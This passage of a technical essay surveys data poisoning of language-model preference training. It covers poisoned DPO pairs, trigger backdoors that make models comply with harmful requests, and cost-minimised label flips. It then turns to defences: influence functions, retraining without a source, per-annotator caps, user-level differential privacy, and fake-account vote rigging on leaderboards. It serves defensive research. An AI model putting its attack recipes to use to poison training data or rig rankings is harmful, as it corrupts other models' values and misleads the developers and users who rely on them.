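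A later experiment suggests one reason. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Training raised the share of prompts for which the model gave the poisoned response a higher probability than the alternative, from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. But when the models wrote their own answers, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

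DPO rewards a change in relative probability, and any particular long response is very improbable. Suppose training raises the probability of the poisoned response from one in a billion to one in ten million, and lowers that of the alternative from one in ten million to one in a billion. The model now favours the poisoned response by a hundred to one but will almost never write either. A developer therefore has to read what the model writes, as well as measure which of two answers it favours, to find out what feedback has done to its values.

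DPO alone does not protect a model from false feedback. Fu and colleagues also used DPO and measured open-ended output, and their strongest attacks worked most of the time. One difference may be that their planted responses were light edits of ordinary answers, so the model needed to change only slightly.

Group relative policy optimisation uses no preference labels. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a fixed rule scores them, and training favours the ones that score higher. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the method essentially robust to preference poisoning by construction, because it takes in no outside labels. Fixed rules suit tasks like arithmetic, but a developer who wants to shape a model's manner, such as its tact, still needs judgments from somewhere.

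### Count or percentage

PoisonBench cannot show whether clean data dilutes false feedback, because its dataset stayed the same size and the number of poisoned pairs rose in proportion to the percentage. If clean data does dilute it, an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the dataset. Otherwise, a fixed number of examples would be enough, however large the dataset became.

Hillel and colleagues varied the number and share of poisoned examples separately in their fake-news experiment. Before training, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time. After training with 200 poisoned examples in a dataset of 2,000, it did so 81% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it still did so 73% of the time, although the poisoned share had fallen from 10% to about 1%. The researchers attribute this to most of the clean examples pulling at right angles to the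 poisoned ones, as described in the first section. These results come from forced-choice tests, and 100 examples would probably have had no visible effect on open-ended answers.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest test of this question. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Because the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

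Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where poisoned examples trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They did not test training on preferences, so their result supports the forced-choice finding from user ratings but cannot replace it. Their pretraining backdoors also did not survive later fine-tuning, although they tested this only on small models.

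Two features of the set-up help explain why dilution failed. First, the fine-tuning runs went through the data once, in batches of 32, with a constant step size, so each poisoned example moved the parameters about as much in a long run as in a short one. Second, later clean batches could still have undone this movement, but almost nothing in them was relevant to the trigger. The researchers matched every poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. The extra clean data were all harmless instructions, so increasing the number of clean examples a hundredfold added little evidence against the backdoor.

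The near-constant result also has limits. When many poisoned examples shared a batch, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate training steps. In the pretraining experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### The cheapest set of label flips

An annotator who cannot add or edit examples can still choose which labels to falsify, and some false labels change the model more than others. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) worked out how many fewer labels an annotator needs to falsify when choosing them carefully.

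They begin with a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of $n$ fixed features. For pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses, and $t_i$ the probability that the label favours the first. Training settles on the weights $w$ at which

$$\sum_i \sigma(w\cdot d_i)\,d_i=\sum_i t_i\,d_i$$

The labels enter only on the right-hand side, as a sum with $n$ components, so any two sets of labels that give the same sum produce the same reward model. Suppose an attacker plans to flip the labels on two pairs that each have feature difference $d$. Flipping a single pair with difference $2d$ instead would shift the sum by the same amount. Such substitutes are common when there are many more pairs than features, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can search for the combination that needs the fewest flips.

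Kusaka and colleagues applied this to an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers. The attack then needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and 20% to 30% fewer on one of 160,800 pairs. On a dataset with fewer training pairs than features, it needed just as many as before. A dishonest annotator thus has more substitutes to choose from when the dataset is bigger, and fewer when the reward model uses more features.

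The reduction in flips is modest, and on the largest dataset the attack also became weaker. There, 5% comes to about 8,000 flips, and the reduced attack still needed at least 5,600. It made answers from the smallest of the three models 27% longer than normal, compared with 55% for the original attack. The theory assumes that an attacker can adjust each probability $t_i$ smoothly, but real labels are binary, and rounding loses some of the effect. It also assumes fixed features, while the experiments trained the whole model.

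The work of Yang and colleagues on DPO, which gave the first section its minimum number of swaps, also yields a limit that takes direction into account. Suppose each swap shifts the gradient by at most $B$. Let $\mu$ be the greatest alignment between any two shifts, on a scale from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel. Then $K$ swaps together can shift the gradient by at most

$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}$$

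For 100 swaps, this limit is $10B$ when all the shifts are at right angles and $100B$ when they are parallel. A slight alignment, $\mu=0.1$, raises it from $10B$ to $33B$. If the clean data pulls away from the attacker's target more strongly than the limit, no choice of 100 swaps can reach the target. If the pull is weaker, an attack may or may not exist.

Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on 50 and 401 pairs from a real preference dataset. They built each target from a known set of 7 or 10 swaps, so a small set of swaps that reached the target was certain to exist. The tests show that an attacker can find such a set, but not how often one exists for a target that somebody actually wants.

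### When clean data pulls back

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who adds new pairs to the dataset. The number of pairs that is sure to be enough grows in proportion to the clean dataset, which seems to be the opposite of a near-constant count. This attacker has more freedom than a dishonest annotator, because they can invent a pair with any feature difference they like. But their goal is also much harder, because they must bring the whole policy close to a chosen target rather than plant a single habit.

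Yang and colleagues first described this as a number the attacker needs. In their later work on robust DPO, they wrote more accurately that a large set "may be needed". Nika and colleagues, who ran no experiments, proved that a certain number is sufficient. Their bound on the number necessary for DPO subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so it is negative for a large dataset and sets no minimum.

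A short calculation with a linear reward model shows when the number has to grow. Take the reward model that the attacker wants, and let $m$ be its lead for the response labelled as the winner in some pair. Measured along the direction of the target, the pair pulls towards it with strength

$$m\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)=\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

This is never more than 0.278, a ceiling that Nika and colleagues use in their bounds. A small lead gives the pair little to pull with, and at a large lead the target already satisfies the pair. If an honest pair contradicts the target, $m$ is negative and the pair pulls away. Training can settle exactly on the target only if all the pulls add up to a fixed amount $R$, which depends on the penalty for large weights. So if $N$ clean pairs pull away with average strength $c$, the number $k$ of injected pairs must satisfy

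$$k\;\ge\;\frac{R+cN}{0.278}$$

If we ignore $R$ and set $c$ to 0.01, the attacker needs at least 360 pairs against 10,000 clean ones and 36,000 against a million, which is 3.6% of the clean pairs in both cases. If $c$ is zero, the minimum no longer depends on $N$.

Differences in how much honest data opposes the false feedback explain most of the apparent conflict. Clean data contains no examples with the attacker's trigger, so hardly anything in it opposes a backdoor, and a fixed number of false examples is enough. Ordinary feedback also contains little that bears on one invented headline. If the target policy differs from honest judgments on every kind of prompt, all the honest data opposes it, and the amount of false feedback needed rises with the amount of honest data. An annotator who can only flip labels cannot add a trigger to the prompts already in the dataset, but each flip removes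 an honest label as well as adding a false one.

The formula leaves out what the model learned before the feedback stage. That earlier learning probably protected the model on the open-ended questions about the invented animal.

The amount of false feedback needed to change a model's values could depend on how much honest feedback covers the same behaviour. A great deal of honest feedback involves candour, so making a model more flattering in general should take a sizeable percentage of false feedback. Honest feedback may almost never address the model's attitude to one small political party, or its conduct when a user mentions a particular company, so a few hundred false examples might be enough to change these, even in a very large dataset.

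### What a percentage cap allows

If a developer limits each source to 1% of the preference pairs, one source can supply up to 100 false examples in a dataset of 10,000 pairs and 10,000 in a dataset of a million. Neither is enough to cause a general shift that requires 3.6% of the data. The limit also prevents a backdoor that takes 250 examples in the small dataset, but in the large one it allows 40 times that number. A cap on the number of examples from each source would stay equally strict as the dataset grew, provided the attacker could not spread them over fake accounts.

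No experiment establishes a safe value for such a cap. In pretraining, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded. With user ratings, 100 examples changed forced-choice answers, but 2,000 did not change open-ended answers about the same kind of claim. A loss function designed for false labels could change these figures. Developers will have to measure the value on their own model, with the training method they use.

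The models in these studies are also small by current standards. The largest in PoisonBench had 32 billion parameters, the largest in Kusaka and colleagues' study had 13 billion, and Hillel and colleagues used models with 7 billion. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, was the only one that a company had released to the public as a finished product, and the researchers poisoned it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, not during the company's own training process.

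Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine. Outsiders also don't know how many ratings a company uses in a round of training, how it filters them or how much weight it gives them. In the GPT-4o update, user ratings supplied one of several reward signals, whereas the experiments with user ratings trained the model on them directly. The extra step could weaken an attack if the other rewards oppose it. It could also strengthen the attack, as repeated selection by a poisoned reward model did in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments.

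## Measuring how much each source influences the model

A developer needs records of which examples came from a source before it can cap their number. It can use the same records to measure the source's influence, either by checking what the source rewards or by finding out how the model changes without it, which takes more work.

### Records for every label

For every label, the developer should record who or what supplied it, when, under which version of the guidelines and through which interface. The developer can't remove a source's labels and retrain without knowing which labels came from that source. The other details affect what a label means.

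*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early preference data. In one interface, workers chose the more helpful of two responses. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. These harmful choices make up over a quarter of about 162,000 comparisons, so anyone who merged the data without a record of which interface each comparison came from would train the model towards harm on those comparisons. A record of dates is also useful, because the pool of workers and the models whose responses they compared both changed during collection.

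Even the format used to collect feedback can change the result. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both 1-to-7 ratings and direct choices for the same pairs of responses. The two formats gave different results in 58% of 500 human comparisons. This figure includes cases where one format gave a tie and the other a preference, so outright reversals are presumably less common.

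Users' reactions need their own source label. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that prompts that led to praise for the model were slightly more toxic than random ones, and that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests. If a developer reuses model-written responses as examples, as OpenAI did before GPT-5.5 developed its goblin habit, the record should name the model that wrote them and any reward used to select them.

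### How concentrated annotation is

A few people often supply much of a dataset. Fifty-six contractors supplied the data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, and five of them provided about half. When Anthropic's researchers chose which crowdworkers to keep working with, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports a team of about 40 contractors, so the average member supplied about 2.5% of the data.

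Recruiting more people does not necessarily solve this. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open dataset with more than 13,500 volunteer contributors, but a small number of them produced a significant proportion of it. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is much less concentrated. Its 3,603 paid annotators completed a median of 26 conversations each, and the most active completed 249. Since at least half completed 26 or more, the most active annotator's share is at most about 0.5%.

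### Comparing matched responses

A developer can measure what a source teaches without a training run. The developer takes pairs of responses that differ in one quality, such as flattery, and checks how often the source prefers the more flattering one, or how much higher a reward model scores it. OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward used this kind of comparison. If a source prefers flattery in 70 of 100 matched pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas a result of 55 could easily be.

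Real pairs of responses usually differ in several ways at once. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a statistical model to estimate how much each of 24 features affected workers' choices in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data. GPT-4 labelled the responses for these features. Explicit and implicit agreement with the user overlapped so much that the researchers warned against relying on the separate estimates of their effects. A developer could fit the same kind of model to each source's preference labels and compare the results.

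A score difference should also be compared with a baseline. For each of 76 occupations, Anthropic's researchers tested a reward model on sentences that differed only in a gendered word. Scores varied between words such as "lady" and "gentleman", but at least as much between words for the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend".

None of these comparisons measures how far the trained model moves, because other sources may reward the same quality or penalise it.

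### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change without a particular example, and does so without retraining. Let $f(\theta)$ be a measured behaviour of a model with parameters $\theta$, such as its error on a set of test pairs. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters after training on $N$ examples, and $\ell_i$ the loss on example $i$. The estimated change in $f$ from removing that example is

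$$\Delta f_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost term, $\nabla\ell_i$, is the example's gradient, the arrow from the first section. The Hessian, $H$, measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives a shift in the parameters, which is large in directions where the data constrain the model only weakly. $\nabla f$ then converts this shift into a change in behaviour. Both steps assume a linear response, which is reasonable for one example among thousands. The estimate for a source is the sum of the estimates for its examples.

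Influence functions require the inverse of the Hessian $H$, but for a reward model with 42 million trainable parameters, $H$ has about $1.8\times10^{15}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an approximation called DataInf. It inverts each example's contribution to $H$ and then averages the inverses, rather than averaging first and inverting the result. This gives a different answer (the average of the inverses of 1 and 3 is 0.67, while the inverse of their average is 0.5), but it needs only dot products between gradients. The researchers also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours on their hardware and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds.

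They then tested whether the method could find biased labels. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses or, in a separate experiment, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. After training a reward model on each set, they estimated how much each pair raised the error on a small set of trusted pairs, in which the preferred responses were concise or free of flattery. They suspected the pairs that raised it most of having biased labels.

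Accuracy was the chance that a flipped pair ranks as more suspect than an unflipped one, where guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Four simpler methods, based on how unusual a pair was or how uncertain the reward model was about it, scored about 0.6. Influence functions also found more flipped pairs than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same rate of false alarms, although current language models might do better.

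A score of 0.711 is too low for automatic deletion. If the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the sycophantic flips also flags about 22% of the other pairs. Because flips are rare, about nine in ten flagged pairs would not be flips. The ranking is more useful for choosing which pairs people should review. When people checked the 100 most suspect pairs in the unaltered data, they judged 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

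Min and colleagues looked for biased labels, so a developer who wanted to find biased annotators would still have to combine the scores of each annotator's pairs. The result also depends on the trusted set. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but the score for length fell to 0.620 when the pairs came from a different dataset. Whoever chooses the set also decides what counts as bias, since a test built on concise answers will flag an annotator who sincerely values thorough ones.

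### Groups whose examples reinforce one another

Adding up the influence estimates for individual pairs can badly understate a group's influence. If 50 nearly identical pairs teach the same lesson, removing one changes little because the other 49 still teach it. Each estimate is therefore small, and their sum can be much smaller than the effect of removing all 50 pairs, which might undo the lesson completely.

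A result in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* by Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) gives the size of the error in the simplest case, identical copies of one example in a two-way classifier. Let $s$ be the share of the curvature in the copies' direction that comes from the copies themselves. Then

$$\text{actual effect}\approx\frac{\text{estimated effect}}{1-s}$$

If the rest of the data supplies half the curvature, the actual effect is twice the estimate, and if it supplies a tenth, ten times the estimate. An incident dataset that makes one correction on a subject no other source covers is close to the second case, so the method is least accurate for a kind of source that a developer has particular reason to check.

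The estimates can still rank groups correctly. Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of similar examples in each of five datasets, retrained simple classifiers without each group, and found rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects. They also studied the crowdworkers who wrote MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs. One worker wrote 35,000 of them, but the number of examples a worker contributed did not predict their influence. Workers who improved the model on one genre of text often made it worse on another, so no single figure can describe a source's influence on every behaviour.

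The ordinary sum does not always rank groups well. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested it with groups of very similar examples on six small models and found it nearly useless on the harder ones. They added a term for each pair of examples in the group, which is positive when the two affect the behaviour in similar ways. This improved the ranking in all six cases, raising the correlation by up to 0.67. But the added term corrects only for curvature in the behaviour measure and keeps the usual estimate of how far the parameters shift, so it would not remove the tenfold error above. They did not check estimates for a language model against retraining.

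### Retraining without a source

The most direct way to measure a source's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare behaviour. But two runs on identical data also differ, because a random number called the seed determines things like the order of the examples. When Heo and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on data chosen by their method, the standard deviation across five seeds ranged from 0.11 to 0.96 points, depending on the test.

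In this invented example, annotators supply 60% of the preference pairs, user ratings 38% and an incident dataset 2%. The score is the percentage of test prompts on which the model agrees with a user's mistaken claim. The developer trains each version with five seeds.

| Training data | Five runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Change from all sources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All sources | 31, 34, 30, 33, 32 | 32 | 1.6 | – |
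| Without annotators | 35, 31, 33, 30, 36 | 33 | 2.5 | +1 (−2.2 to +4.2) |
| Without user ratings | 24, 27, 22, 23, 24 | 24 | 1.9 | −8 (−10.5 to −5.5) |
| Without incident data | 37, 38, 34, 38, 38 | 37 | 1.7 | +5 (+2.6 to +7.4) |

User ratings make the model more agreeable and the incident data makes it less so, and both intervals exclude zero. The annotators supply most of the pairs, but removing their pairs has no detectable effect on this behaviour. With a single run of each version, the developer might have compared 30 with 36 and concluded that the annotators were holding agreement down. Five runs of each are still too few to detect small effects. Even if both versions varied as little as the full model, the developer would need about 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point.

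Removing 60% of the data also leaves less to train on, so the developer can remove a random 60% as a control to separate that effect from what the annotators taught. If two sources teach the same thing, removing only one may change nothing, so the developer can also remove likely duplicates together. A developer who tests three sources on 20 behaviours makes 60 comparisons, and about three of them will fall outside a 95% interval by chance.

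The table already requires 20 training runs. To reduce that number, developers can use matched comparisons and influence estimates to choose a few suspect sources, then retrain only without those. Incident datasets should be included among these sources whatever their estimated influence.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Developers may want to drop annotators whose judgments look unreliable. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how this would change a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average, so dropping the other half makes the data stricter.

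Both effects may be smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Removing half the raters moves the overall average by only about half the gap, or 6.6 points. In the appendix's simulations, which used five raters at a time, 17 prompts flipped with only consistent raters and 11 with only inconsistent ones. The published figure is 18.6%, but 17 is not 18.6% of any whole number of prompts. If that figure adds the two counts, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of prompts.

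The definition of consistency matters more. The researchers divided the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 therefore counts as more consistent than someone who gives 90 to a request for encouragement and 10 to a question about helping a friend, though the second person may be judging more carefully. Filtering raters by this measure could favour people who react to the topic over people who distinguish between requests, which might also help explain why the consistent raters were harsher.

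Asking an annotator the same question twice is a fairer check. In another dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even at 8%, an annotator would have to label about 200 items to reach 15 repeats, and many label far fewer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found that extremely low reliability scores in one large dataset came mainly from people with very few labels. A strict cut-off would therefore remove many people about whom the developer knows almost nothing.

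Even with a good measure, which annotators to remove depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators extend the developer's judgment, it makes sense to remove those who disagree with the developer. If their answers are evidence about some question, such as whether a reply is dangerous, it makes sense to remove those who are often wrong. But if they have authority to decide because they represent the public, removing people for being undecided takes away their say. In the harm dataset, it would also have moved the verdict towards the stricter raters.

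## Capping what one person or account can contribute

A developer can decide in advance how much any one person may contribute, without measuring influence, which takes repeated training runs or rough estimates. For example, in a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 preference pairs, one annotator supplies 2,000 and 80 others supply 100 each. A cap of 200 pairs per account cuts the first annotator's share from 20% to about 2.4% (200 of 8,200). But if that annotator replaces the account with ten fake ones that each supply 200 pairs, the share returns to 20%.

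### Limiting pairs, weight or gradient

The simplest rule is to drop any pairs over the cap. The developer should choose the 200 pairs to keep at random, since a rule that keeps the first 200 lets a dishonest annotator put the false ones first. Dropping pairs can waste a lot of data. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, five of the 56 contractors provided about half the data. If each of those five gave the same amount, and each of the other 51 gave the same smaller amount, a cap at twice the smaller amount would cut the five's combined share from a half to about a sixth, but discard 40% of the data.

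Another option is to keep all 2,000 pairs and multiply the weight of each by 0.1, so that they count as 200. If the annotator leans towards blunt answers, that lean has the same effect on training as it would with 200 pairs at full weight, but the random variation in the annotator's judgments has less. By the square-root rule from the first section, the random parts of 200 full-weight pairs add up to a length of about 14, while those of 2,000 pairs at a tenth of the weight add up to about 4.5. Downweighting therefore reflects the annotator's views more accurately.

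Neither rule accounts for how much a person's pairs push the model in the same direction. A third rule does this by averaging the gradients of a person's pairs and clipping the average at a fixed length. If every pair has a gradient of length 1, the average over 100 pairs has length 1 when the gradients are aligned and about 0.1 when their directions are random. Clipping at 0.5 halves the aligned average and does not change the random one. This restrains a concentrated push better than capping the number of pairs does, but it also restrains a careful annotator who consistently applies one principle more than it restrains a careless one.

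Lowering the cap reduces the influence of heavy contributors but discards more useful data. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* that the best cap was close to the median number of examples per user, about 128 for posts on the question site Stack Overflow and 16 for a collection of news sites. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, also suggests starting at the median.

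In the invented dataset, the median contribution is 100 pairs. An attacker who wants 20% of the pairs needs 10 accounts when the cap is 200 and 20 accounts when it is 100. At a cap of 50 the attacker still needs only 20, because the honest annotators have also lost half their pairs. Once everyone is at the cap, lowering it further discards honest work without increasing the number of accounts an attacker needs.

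A cap at the median can also be too strict. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on Enron emails. The median sender had 2 pieces of text in the data, and the most prolific had 5,049. Capping each sender at 2 pieces instead of 10 raised the model's perplexity from 19.5 to 23.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

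A developer also has to decide what period a cap covers. An annotator who gives 200 pairs to each of twelve monthly training runs gives 2,400 in a year, and if each run starts from the previous model, the effects of those pairs can build up. A lifetime cap prevents this but eventually excludes every long-serving annotator. A limit over a moving period, such as the past year, is a compromise.

Some examples belong to several people, such as the user who wrote the prompt and the annotators who compared the answers. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes a way to keep as many examples as possible without letting anyone exceed their cap. But *It's My Data Too* (2025) points out that methods with this aim tend to keep examples that involve fewer people. In preference data, they could discard the pairs that several annotators have judged, which are the best evidence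 of where people disagree.

### User-level differential privacy

The strictest cap is user-level differential privacy, which is meant to hide whether a training run used a person's data at all. It does this by limiting how much all of that person's data together can change the result, whatever the data contains.

Let $D$ be a dataset, $D'$ the same dataset without one user's contributions, and $M$ the training process, which includes random choices. For every set $O$ of possible trained models, the process must satisfy

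$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

and the same must hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. $O$ could be all the models that flatter users on more than half of a set of test prompts. With $\varepsilon=1$, one user's feedback can make such a model at most about 2.7 times as likely, plus the allowance $\delta$, which is usually tiny. This is a direct limit on influence, although it applies to probabilities and not to the size of a change in behaviour.

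One training method that meets this condition repeats five steps:

1. Choose a random batch of users.
2. For each user, take a sample of their examples and average the gradients.
3. Clip each user's average gradient to a maximum length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every parameter, with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
5. Divide by the expected number of users in a batch and take a training step.

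Because of the third step, adding or removing a user changes the sum by at most $C$. With $\sigma=1$, the noise in any direction is typically as large as this change and helps hide it. Clipping each example's gradient separately would still let a user with 50 examples in the batch push up to 50 times as hard as a user with one. Clipping each user's gradient without adding noise limits how hard a user can push at each step, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the finished model, because small pushes can accumulate over thousands of steps.

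The noise interferes with training because it is added separately to each parameter. With $d$ parameters, its total length is about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$. For a million parameters and $\sigma=1$, that is $1{,}000\,C$, the same length as the combined gradient of 1,000 users who all push as hard as possible in the same direction. Most of the noise moves the model in ways unrelated to what users are trying to teach.

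Chua and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on up to 10 pieces of text per sender. Its perplexity rose from 18.6 without noise to 29.9 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 34.0 at $\varepsilon=1$. Charles and colleagues got a more encouraging result the same year with a 350-million-parameter model and data from 342,477 Stack Overflow users. Private fine-tuning always produced a better model than no fine-tuning, so the model learned from the users despite the noise.

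Both experiments trained models to predict text, whereas *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to preference labels. Its summarisation task used 50 labels from each of 1,800 users, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the model before preference training. At $\varepsilon=3$, every private method won less than half the time, so by this measure the feedback had made the summaries worse. At $\varepsilon=8$, the best method's win rate on a two-billion-parameter model rose from 39% to 63%.

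Zhang and colleagues protect only the labels and treat the prompts and responses as public. This approach suits annotators who choose between supplied answers, but not chatbot users who write their own prompts. The limit carries over from the reward model to any policy trained with it, provided the later training doesn't use the same people's feedback. If a developer limits users' ratings in the reward model but also turns highly rated conversations into example answers for training, the limit doesn't cover the ratings' influence through those examples.

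Later work has reduced the performance lost to privacy protections, mostly when the protected unit is smaller than a person. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, guarantee privacy for single examples. They add noise only in the few directions that matter most for a task, and report results close to those of ordinary training. Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, still describes the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only when training the reward model, and outperform earlier private methods on Anthropic's preference data.

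Group relative policy optimisation scores several answers to the same prompt. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) combine the gradients of all the answers to a prompt and clip the total once. On two mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way at $\varepsilon=8$ kept 85% to 90% of the improvement from ordinary training, but it kept only 45% on a test of common sense. The privacy guarantee covers one prompt, so it weakens for anyone who supplies several.

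### What a group can do

The guarantee for a single user implies a weaker one for $k$ users who work together. Let $P_0$ be the probability of some outcome when all $k$ contribute, and $P_j$ its probability after $j$ of them have left. Applying the definition once for each departure gives

$$P_0\le e^{\varepsilon}P_1+\delta\le e^{2\varepsilon}P_2+\delta(1+e^{\varepsilon})\le\dots\le e^{k\varepsilon}P_k+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

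If $\delta$ is small enough to ignore, $k$ users can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The table shows this limit for an outcome that would have a probability of 0.1% without their feedback.

| Colluding users | Highest probability at $\varepsilon=1$ | At $\varepsilon=3$ | At $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.0% | no useful limit |
| 2 | 0.74% | 40% | no useful limit |
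| 3 | 2.0% | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| 6 | 40% | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| 7 | no useful limit | no useful limit | no useful limit |

For seven users at $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives an upper limit of 110%. Applying the definition to the opposite outcome lowers this to 99.9%, which is still too high to be useful. At $\varepsilon=8$, the level at which private preference training worked in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the definition gives no useful limit for an outcome this rare, even with one user. These figures are upper limits, not predictions. Privacy audits, which plant known examples in the data, can test how close an attacker can get to them.

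Fake accounts count as separate users, so one person with ten accounts is covered only by the weaker guarantee for a group of ten. Repeated training also weakens the guarantee. Zheng and colleagues give the basic rule that the $\varepsilon$ values of successive runs on the same data add up, so twelve monthly runs at $\varepsilon=1$ together guarantee only $\varepsilon=12$. More careful accounting can give a lower total.

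### Fake accounts and manipulated votes

Much of the evidence on manipulated preferences comes from public rankings of language models, not from training. On Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into scores. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that simple text classifiers could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy, so an attacker could tell when to vote for it.

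The researchers then simulated the attack on past votes. Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 prompts, because the attacker had to wait for that model to appear. A limit on prompts would therefore hinder this attacker far more than the same limit on votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can help a model without waiting for it to appear in a matchup. Every vote indirectly affects the scores of several models, so the attacker can vote on other models instead. In their simulation, hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

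In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested similar strategies on about 100,000 votes. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and fewer than 2,000 could raise a model by two or three. The number of strategic votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. This fits the earlier finding that false feedback has to grow along with honest feedback when both concern the same question, as they do when everyone votes on the same models.

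These experiments show that an attacker could distort an open voting system, but none of them trained a model on the manipulated votes, so they don't show how those votes would change a model's values. Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

The defences are easier to transfer to training. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of $N$ actions, when each account may perform at most $m$, as

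$$\lceil N/m\rceil\,c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

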